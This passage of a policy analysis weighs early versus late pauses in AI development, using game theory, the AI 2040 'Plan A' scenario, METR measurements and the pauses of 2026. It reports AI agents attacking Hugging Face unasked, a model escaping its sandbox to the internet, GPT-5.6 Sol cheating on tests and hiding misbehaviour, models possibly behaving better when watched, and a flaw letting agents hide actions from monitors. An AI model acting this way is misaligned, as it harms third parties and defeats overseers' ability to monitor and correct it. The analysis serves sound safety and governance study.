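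Slowing by stages also does fairly well measured in researcher-years. In the five-year example, suppose a society spreads its year of delay across the whole period. AI progress continues at full speed today and slows steadily until, just before the threshold, each year's worth of progress takes 1.4 years. If the safety field's growth follows capability, this adds 1,160 researcher-years, compared with 600 for a pause now and 1,556 for a pause at the threshold. In the mixed case, it adds 1,429, compared with 1,131 for a pause now and 1,633 for a pause at the threshold.

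The staged plan is also less fragile. If a society following it loses the ability to slow down when a year's worth of progress still remains, it has already gained nearly eight months, while a society that was saving all of its delay for the end has gained nothing.

### Two countries that could both wait

Carlsmith thinks the danger of extinction can change the incentives to race. Many people assume that no country will slow down while a rival might keep going. Axios compared the position of AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

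In his example, if one country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise that country shapes the world that follows. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival does. If both go slowly, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between those two worlds. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is going to wait, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%.

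The following values are only an illustration, because Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good each future would be. Suppose country A values a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Assume also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average value to country A.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
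| Country A waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country A rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Whether both countries are waiting or both are rushing, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. With these numbers, country A should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to wait too. Inspectors and chip monitoring can raise that likelihood, so they may affect what a country does before anyone has slowed down.

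The result depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. If going slowly lowered the risk only to 30%, country A would have to be 86% sure that its rival would go slowly too. If it lowered the risk only to 40%, country A should rush even if its rival was certain to go slowly. Countries therefore have more reason to agree on a delay when safety research is productive, which is a point in favour of delaying later, when there are better models to study.

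Country A would also do better by rushing if it were so hostile to its rival that it valued a future led by that rival at nothing and a shared one at only 0.5. Carlsmith admits that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might race whatever others did, and wouldn't want a deal.

### Time for AI systems to do the research

Carlsmith thinks the length of a pause would still matter if AI systems ended up doing most of the safety research, because some of the work would be serial. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait a month for the result of a month-long training run.

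Carlsmith still puts much of his hope in automated research, because human researchers are so few and slow that they would need a very long time to solve a hard version of the problem. A rule that shut down nearly all AI would therefore waste much of the time it gained. The rule has to leave safety researchers with strong models and enough chips to run them. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather wait for people with enhanced intelligence, but Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade.

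Carlsmith doubts that an international pause could last for decades, mainly because a small team could look for better training methods in secret, even though large data centres are hard to hide. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

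A pause would probably slow this progress by leaving fewer people and chips for experiments, although AI researchers could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could control chips well enough to prevent a catastrophe for at least a few years. He thinks these would be the most valuable years for alignment research anyway.

### A plan to reach superintelligence in 2040

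The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a staged slowdown year by year. The project calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, had argued in 2022 that delay is worth most near the end. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

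In the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first build the means to stop. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. The inspection technology would take one or two years to get ready, so governments that started only in an emergency would not have it in time.

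The deal also forbids a rapid takeoff driven by automated AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Data centres that train frontier models must publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques they use, which should help outside safety researchers and make cheating easier to spot.

Under these rules, companies in both countries train stronger models from the early 2030s, up to a shared capability limit that the two governments raise together. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the most gifted people. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, dates the start of this near-total pause to around 2035. Astral Codex Ten says the pause is planned to last about ten years, but also that AI systems take over some powers of government around 2040, which leaves only about five years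 in the scenario.

If superintelligence is the threshold, this is a long late pause with years of preparation. Most of the research happens during the pause, and AI systems do nearly all of it. Nobody has to trust these systems at first, because they work in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers also create some misaligned systems on purpose, under tight control, to study how they behave.

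The first aim is to get AI systems to do honest alignment research instead of faking it. After that, the plan allows for tens of billions of researcher-years, compared with about 5,000 in the five-year example. Even if a year of an AI system's work achieved only a ten-thousandth as much as a year of a person's, this would be at least 200 times as much research. But people would still need a way to tell good results from bad ones, and they would have only a few years to find one. They would also use that time to decide what values the AI systems should have and how society should share the wealth the systems produce.

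The plan doesn't call for a longer wait, because its authors expect the agreement to break down eventually. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. Someone might also train a dangerous system on the hidden 1.5% of chips, though the project thinks this would take more than a decade. Carlsmith cites a figure that the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with 1.5% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in about four years. The two figures measure different things, since matching a paused rival is easier than gaining a decisive advantage over it. But if four years is closer to the truth, the pause in the mid-2030s would already be about as long as is safe.

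### What companies and their staff asked for in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 letter signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, asked for an international framework now and left the slowing for later. According to Axios, the signatories' reason was that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one company from slowing alone. This is a good reason to start building the means to slow now, but it doesn't establish when to use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and spoke of a need to pace AI "as the models get more capable".

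The companies' statements left the timing similarly open. In June, Anthropic called for a means of coordinating a global pause, because it thought AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI said it expected coordination, including slower frontier development, to become more important. In a stag hunt, the companies could all mean these statements and still keep racing, because each would be waiting for proof that the others had slowed.

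Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave a more definite reason to act now. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

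This argument explains why a year of delay might be worth more in 2026 than in 2023, but not why waiting until 2028 would be worse, since researchers could presumably learn even more from the models by then. Amodei's case for acting now rests on two other reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

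In September, Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei left it to companies and governments in democratic countries to limit the pace of AI, and then to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take so long to pass.

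By the end of November, Amodei (2026) had suggested a specific law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly stronger model to help build future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. This comes close to Carlsmith's idea, because the agency could slow development further as AI became more dangerous.

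It would gain far less than a year or two. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much several measures would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
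| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they make the generous assumption that the waiting period applies to every improvement in AI models. Under the same modeling assumptions, Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run puts off dangerous capabilities by even less, two or three days. To gain a full year, the agency would have to make the waiting period much longer than 90 days or also slow development in some other way.

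Lifland thinks that even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. His preferred version of the staged approach starts with pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating something like Plan A. Developers would resume only if the talks failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

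### Preparing for a stop that never comes

People who want to stop AI now suspect that preparing to stop will become a substitute for stopping. A company can say every year that its means of stopping need more work, or that the danger isn't yet great enough to use them. Amodei's essay proposing the waiting period also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei hadn't explained how he would find this out or why he would then stop.

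A similar complaint had already appeared in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori replied on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI that the essay's proposals would not address catastrophic risk. He argued that governments have to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. Restricting only releases would leave companies free to keep building stronger systems for their own use.

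The means to stop can also weaken while people are building them. Mowshowitz welcomed the promise of employee-like access for evaluators, but said the companies weren't giving it in full, partly because they had trade secrets to protect. Carlsmith's flexible standards have a related weakness. If a rival's progress justifies relaxing them, developers may be allowed to speed up just when the race is most dangerous.

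Plan A and Amodei's waiting period differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under Plan A, AI stops advancing at the current ceiling until both governments agree to raise it. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company can go ahead after 90 days unless the agency steps in. The suspicion that preparation will never lead to a stop is therefore a much stronger objection to a waiting period like Amodei's than to a ceiling like Plan A's.

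### Brakes in the wrong hands

A mechanism that makes it easy to slow or stop AI development is also easy to misuse. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about regulators within one country, because they can approve a company's next model without owning any AI, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them.

Approval is much harder between rival countries. If the United States wanted to take the next step, inspectors would need to see how its models worked, and the American government would assume that any secrets they learned would reach China. Those secrets could help hidden projects catch up, which would shorten how long a pause could safely last. The countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything, but the leader would give up its lead in algorithms. They could merge their work into a single project,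 or let one country enforce the rules through military superiority, but either would give enormous power to whoever was in charge.

Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be extremely frightening in itself, much more so than monitoring chips. He also warns that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. But an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in a company or a government, and a slower one would give societies more time to build checks against such concentration.

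Some readers expect governments to use the tools for a pause in ways their designers didn't intend. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies, because a takeover would be a simpler promise to voters than a complicated deal with China. Others fear that a pause would exempt intelligence agencies, which would then have the most advanced AI to themselves. A government could also slow or stop AI development too soon and lose ground to its rivals while the danger was still low.

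Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness and giving the rules an expiry date. An expiry date makes it harder for anyone to hold on to emergency powers, but it could also end the restrictions when they are most needed. A ten-year treaty signed in 2028 would lapse in 2038, two years before Plan A's projected date for superintelligence.

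## Whether developers would recognise the threshold and stop in time

A society could lose a late pause because a treaty lapses two years too soon, because developers pass the threshold without noticing it, or because they notice it but can't stop soon enough. A society that plans to wait should therefore multiply the value of the late year by the probability of getting it.

### Discounting the late year

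Suppose a late year of delay is worth R early ones. Let p be the chance that a society planning a late pause gets it, and q the chance that a society trying for an early slowdown gets that. On average, the late plan is better when

p · R > q

The table shows how likely a late pause must be for waiting to be the better choice, at three values of R. In the five-year example, growth in the number of researchers made R about 1.4 when half of that growth depended on capability and 2.6 when all of it did. Some supporters of waiting put R at 10.

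| R | Late plan wins if p is above | If q is 50% | If q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% of q | 33% | 13% |
| 2.6 | 38% of q | 19% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% of q | 5% | 2% |

An early slowdown is hard to get. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, and the leading developers carried on. People who want an early slowdown often argue that a late pause is unlikely to happen, but the comparison depends on the chances of both. If a year's slowdown early on has only a 10% chance of happening and R is 2.6, a year's pause later needs only about a 4% chance to buy as much safety research in expectation.

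There is still reason to expect p to be lower than q, because a late pause requires more things to go right. Someone has to recognise that the threshold is near, the people in charge have to decide to stop, and the halt has to take effect in time and hold for the whole year. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, p is 24%. An early slowdown needs only the decision and a halt that holds, so at the same odds q is 49%, and the late plan is better only if R is above two.

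The decision might be easier near the threshold, when the danger is plainer. If that raised its chance from 70% to 95%, p would be 33% and R would only have to exceed 1.5.

A society that tries for an early year and fails can usually try again later. Trying early first then gains, on average,

q + (1 − q) · p · R

early years, compared with p · R for a society that only tries late. Trying early first is better whenever p · R is below one, however small q is. Someone who puts R at 2.6 should therefore skip the early attempt only if a late pause is more than 38% likely. This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm later and that a successful one uses up the society's only year.

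### When the tests run out

METR, a nonprofit, produces one of the most widely used measures of AI capability, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May, models had reached the top of the range these tasks covered, and METR warned on its public tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

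The following month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon is about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and even the lowest has a 95% confidence interval of five to 40 hours.

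If time horizons double every four months, going from 11 hours to 270 takes about 18 months. The test result therefore left GPT-5.6 Sol's position uncertain by about a year and a half of progress, while a society planning a late pause needs to know when the last year begins. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That is a sensible way to judge a model that continues the trend, but it could miss one that breaks from it.

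OpenAI was better at recognising a level it had defined in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. About seven months later, on 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next flagship model, Astra, was Critical.

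OpenAI's ordinary tests ran out here as well. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. Its staff built a new version from 20 recent flaws and also had experts set Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. They spotted the change before release, which is what a safety policy is supposed to achieve. But they spotted it in a model that already existed. If Critical had been the threshold in this report's sense, OpenAI would have recognised it after crossing it. (It was not, in OpenAI's judgement, because the company believed that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release.)

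### A line that Anthropic may have crossed in July

Anthropic has set itself a threshold that bears more directly on losing control of AI. The company reaches it when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

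Five days later, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had put its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold in a safety report, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

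Judging by expected models is cautious, and a society that wants to stop before a threshold would have to do the same. But if the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took nearly four months to declare it, a period in which time horizons double at the pace assumed above.

More careful measurement might not have settled the matter. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, with access to private data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The interval includes values both below and above a threshold of two. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the same findings and Anthropic's policy and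 thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

The speed-up also surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one well-known forecaster had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They were surprised partly because the strongest evidence came from models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

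A government would find it even harder to recognise a threshold from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He may be right, but then the officials who might order a halt need private access to the evidence.

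### Models that behave better when watched

Developers could also miss the threshold because a model conceals what it can do or how it would behave. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but obviously enough that people caught it. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

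About two months later, OpenAI reported an improvement of this kind. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment that also contained tempting but off-limits targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits this to better alignment training, and it may well be correct. But a model that recognised the test would have produced the same result, so we can't use these results to distinguish between the two explanations.

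One response is to use rules that don't require anyone to recognise a threshold, such as a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland prefers such a cap to blocking models once they reach a certain capability. Lifland also supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is so weak. Lotz reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Enforcing such a limit would require measurements that METR could not make reliably even for GPT-5.6 Sol.

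### Leaving a margin

A society that can't locate the threshold exactly can still aim to stop some way before its best estimate. Doing so gives up a little of the extra value of a late year of delay, but lowers the risk of stopping too late and losing all of it.

A simple calculation shows how much margin to leave. Take the five-year example with capability-driven growth, and suppose the error in the estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. The true threshold then has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a year of the estimate. If the society plans to stop x years before the estimate, the average value of the pause, measured in years at today's level, is

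R^(1 − x/5) · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the chance that the threshold has not yet arrived.

| R | Value if the society aims exactly at the estimate | Best margin | Value with the best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 years | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7 months | 5.5 |

Planning to stop exactly at the estimated threshold leaves a 50% chance of stopping too late. With R at 2.6, that risk removes most of the late pause's advantage, and planning to stop 16 months earlier recovers much of it. Even someone who thinks a late year is worth ten of today's should aim to stop seven months before the expected threshold. If the estimate is less accurate than assumed here, the best margin for R at 2.6 is longer.

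The calculation assumes that the value of a year of delay rises smoothly, so it doesn't apply to the burst of research in Bostrom's model. A society that stopped before the threshold would miss that burst.

### Stopping distance

AI would keep advancing after somebody raised the alarm, first while developers decided to stop and then while they carried out the halt. If time horizons double every four months, a year's delay would allow three doublings. Models that could complete 12-hour tasks when the alarm was raised could complete 96-hour tasks, or more than two weeks of a person's work, by the time development halted.

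The time needed to stop varies enormously depending on who has to stop. Within a company, it can be so short that AI hardly advances in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour during training. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

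A treaty is at the other extreme. Its supporters have to win over the public and politicians, work out how to track chips, and negotiate, probably through at least one failed round. Governments also often allow a year or two before an agreement takes effect. Two years is six doublings, enough to take AI from 12-hour tasks to tasks that would take a person more than four months. This delay is the strongest support for Grace's claim that nobody can stop AI at a precise moment.

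Some people reply that a halt doesn't have to begin with a treaty. The American government could order a handful of companies to stop, get most of the effect almost immediately, and work out the details later. Negotiations with China would take longer, but American companies could stay paused during them for as long as the American lead lasted. If such an order took two months, the length of task models can complete would grow from 12 hours to 17, a far smaller increase than during treaty negotiations.

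Governments have shown that they can act quickly on AI when something frightens them. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But controlling which models companies release doesn't stop research, because a company can still use a model it can't release to build the next one.

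A quick halt also depends on someone being willing to order it. Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, even after a summer of serious incidents. A halt would be expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. A president might hesitate to risk that wealth over a disputed measurement. The legal power to halt domestic companies within weeks shortens the delay only if the warning is convincing.

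The time needed to arrange a halt has to be added to the margin for error. With R at 2.6, a society should aim for the halt to take effect 1.3 years before the expected threshold. People would have to start arranging it 2.3 years before the expected threshold if that takes a year, or about a year and a half before if it takes two months.

### Promises to stop at a stated level

AI companies have tried to decide in advance when to stop by writing it into their safety policies. Such a policy lists levels of dangerous capability, how the company will test for them, and the safeguards a model needs at each level. It creates a stopping point if the company also promises to halt when a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready.

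Testing for danger and promising in advance to pause could help with two of the four steps in a late pause. The tests are supposed to show when danger is near, and the promise is supposed to replace a difficult decision under pressure with one made calmly years before. But the company gives up nothing by making the promise, and by the time it has to pause, when the sacrifice is greatest, competitors may be close behind. The people who have to keep the promise are also usually free to rewrite it.

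In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company defended the change by considering what would happen if a single developer paused to put safety measures in place. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

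That reasoning makes sense for a single company, since a pause that hands the lead to a less careful rival may not reduce the risk. But it is a problem for a society counting on a late pause. Leads among American companies are short, so the new condition could release Anthropic from having to stop in the kind of race that makes a catastrophe more likely. Amodei's later promise to stop depends on what the company believes, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

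In 2026, companies' responses to events mattered at least as much as their promises. A company with a weaker written promise may still stop. Anthropic delayed part of its training nine months after dropping the pledge. OpenAI's pauses in August also went further than its policy. The company said that what it was seeing required an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

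### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some of their work between July and December.

| Company | What it held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Between the July incident and 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More than two weeks |
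| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | About 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | No end date announced |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until protections against misuse improve |

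Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

OpenAI paused some training in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The largest training runs stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and extend its monitoring. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. The company said the effort was very costly and had delayed its research.

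The pause also shows that stopping AI work can interrupt safety research. OpenAI halted a significant number of research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, but that work also stopped until it was moved. In the growth model, safety researchers work normally throughout a pause, which would not be quite true of a pause that followed a security failure.

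OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed.

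The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that their trial review earlier in the year had found a weakness OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every such flaw in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so for now the company that stops also decides when it is safe to start again.

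OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is more encouraging for a late pause than the two halts in training, because the company held a model back before releasing it. But cancelling a release gives up the income from only one model, and the research behind it can continue.

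### A delay that outsiders cannot see

Amodei presented Anthropic's November delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. If so, companies will sometimes delay without an incident to prompt them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is also holding back the general release of new advanced models.

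Critics doubt how much Anthropic gave up. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. In October, Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks it disclosed to investors. It released new versions of its main models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

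The blog's author nevertheless believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. StanislavKrym's readers debated the same question. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a group of models and reached a natural gap before the next. Another expected an employee to speak up if the company was using the announcement as cover.

These doubts matter most if other companies are to stop too, because a rival that can't confirm Anthropic's delay has little reason to match it. Anthropic's longest delay of the year was easier to see. It held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later said this had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. But Anthropic had already trained Mythos by then, so what it delayed was the release.

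### How much research the pauses bought

If 1,000 people work on safety, delaying the threshold by two weeks gives them about 38 more researcher-years, and delaying it by a year gives them 1,000. They gain the 38 researcher-years only if the developer doesn't make up the lost training time and no other developer reaches the threshold first.

OpenAI's pauses probably did not meet the second condition. Anthropic kept training while OpenAI was holding back in August and September. METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October. If Anthropic was ahead at the time, OpenAI's pauses did not move the threshold.

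Anthropic's own delay looks larger, at six weeks, which would give 1,000 people 115 researcher-years. But the AI Futures Project estimates the real delay at two or three days, which would give them only five to eight. Lifland thought that estimate was slightly too low.

Anthropic's staff transfers may have done more for safety than the delay itself. By the end of November, Anthropic had transferred dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. If 130 people stay in their new jobs for a year, they will do 130 person-years of work, though much of it will go into securing Anthropic's systems rather than research. Anthropic could have made these transfers without delaying any training, but a delay makes capability staff easier to spare because they have less to do.

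The events of 2026 are some evidence that companies will become readier to stop as the danger grows. None of the leading developers paused when the public letter asked them to in 2023, but two of them held back training in 2026, at some cost. Greater readiness to stop would raise p relative to q. But the longest halt to training lasted only weeks, each company chose its own restart date, and the leading developers never all stopped at the same time. A one-year late pause would be 26 times as long as OpenAI's two-week halt in August, and it would have to bind every serious competitor at once, possibly without a new incident to persuade them.

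## Whether an early pause uses up or adds to later delay

Saving delay for the end makes sense only if delaying AI now leaves less delay for later. The comparison of early and late plans has so far assumed that a society gets one year and no more. Suppose instead that it can pause now and still try to pause again near the threshold. The early pause gains a year at today's level of AI, and its cost is any damage it does to the chance of a late pause. If it lowers that chance by x, and a late year is worth R early ones, the early pause is still worthwhile when

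x · R < 1

If R is 2.6, an early pause does net harm only if it makes a late one more than 38 percentage points less likely. If R is 10, a drop of more than ten points is enough. In the four-step example, a late pause had a 24–33% chance of happening. At those odds, someone who puts R at 2.6 should want the early pause even if it made a late one impossible, because the loss would be worth at most 0.86 of an early year. If R is 10, the loss could be worth more than three early years, so there is much more reason to ask how much an early pause reduces the chance of a late one.

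An early pause could use up a developer's lead or the public's patience. The delay could also disappear if AI capabilities catch up to where they would have been before they reach the threshold.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for six months before the rival catches up. If it pauses for four months now, it has only two left for crunch time. Stein-Perlman treats using up a lead in this way as the exception. He thinks slowing AI now mostly doesn't reduce anyone's ability to slow it later, because a policy that slowed dangerous AI once would make similar policies more likely.

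A rule that slows only the front-runners uses up the lead that would let them pause later. If two developers are six months apart, a six-month ban on training anything stronger than the leader's current model lets the follower catch up. The threshold arrives six months later, but the leader can no longer pause alone without falling behind. If higher chip prices instead held both developers to half speed for a year, the threshold would also move back by six months, and the leader would keep its lead. During the slowdown, the lead would even grow in calendar time, because the follower would need a year to make six months' worth of progress. Better secrecy would widen the lead further, since it slows followers more than leaders.

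Someone can want all the leading companies to slow down together in crunch time but oppose the same agreement today, because it would now mostly give companies outside the agreement time to catch up. Those companies might then determine how fast AI advances in crunch time. A short American moratorium has the same drawback.

A pause that binds every serious developer doesn't use up anyone's lead. But the lead would matter again if the agreement collapsed, because developers might resume with smaller gaps between them than when they stopped.

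### How far ahead the United States is

How long the United States could pause without China depends on the American lead. Researchers usually measure that lead by taking a Chinese model and checking how much earlier an American model of about the same ability came out. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

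In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier and matched one from four months earlier at cyber tasks.

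Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The lag of open models therefore shows how long a new ability stays with a few companies. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months since January 2026. For cyber abilities alone, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months this year, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). A later estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

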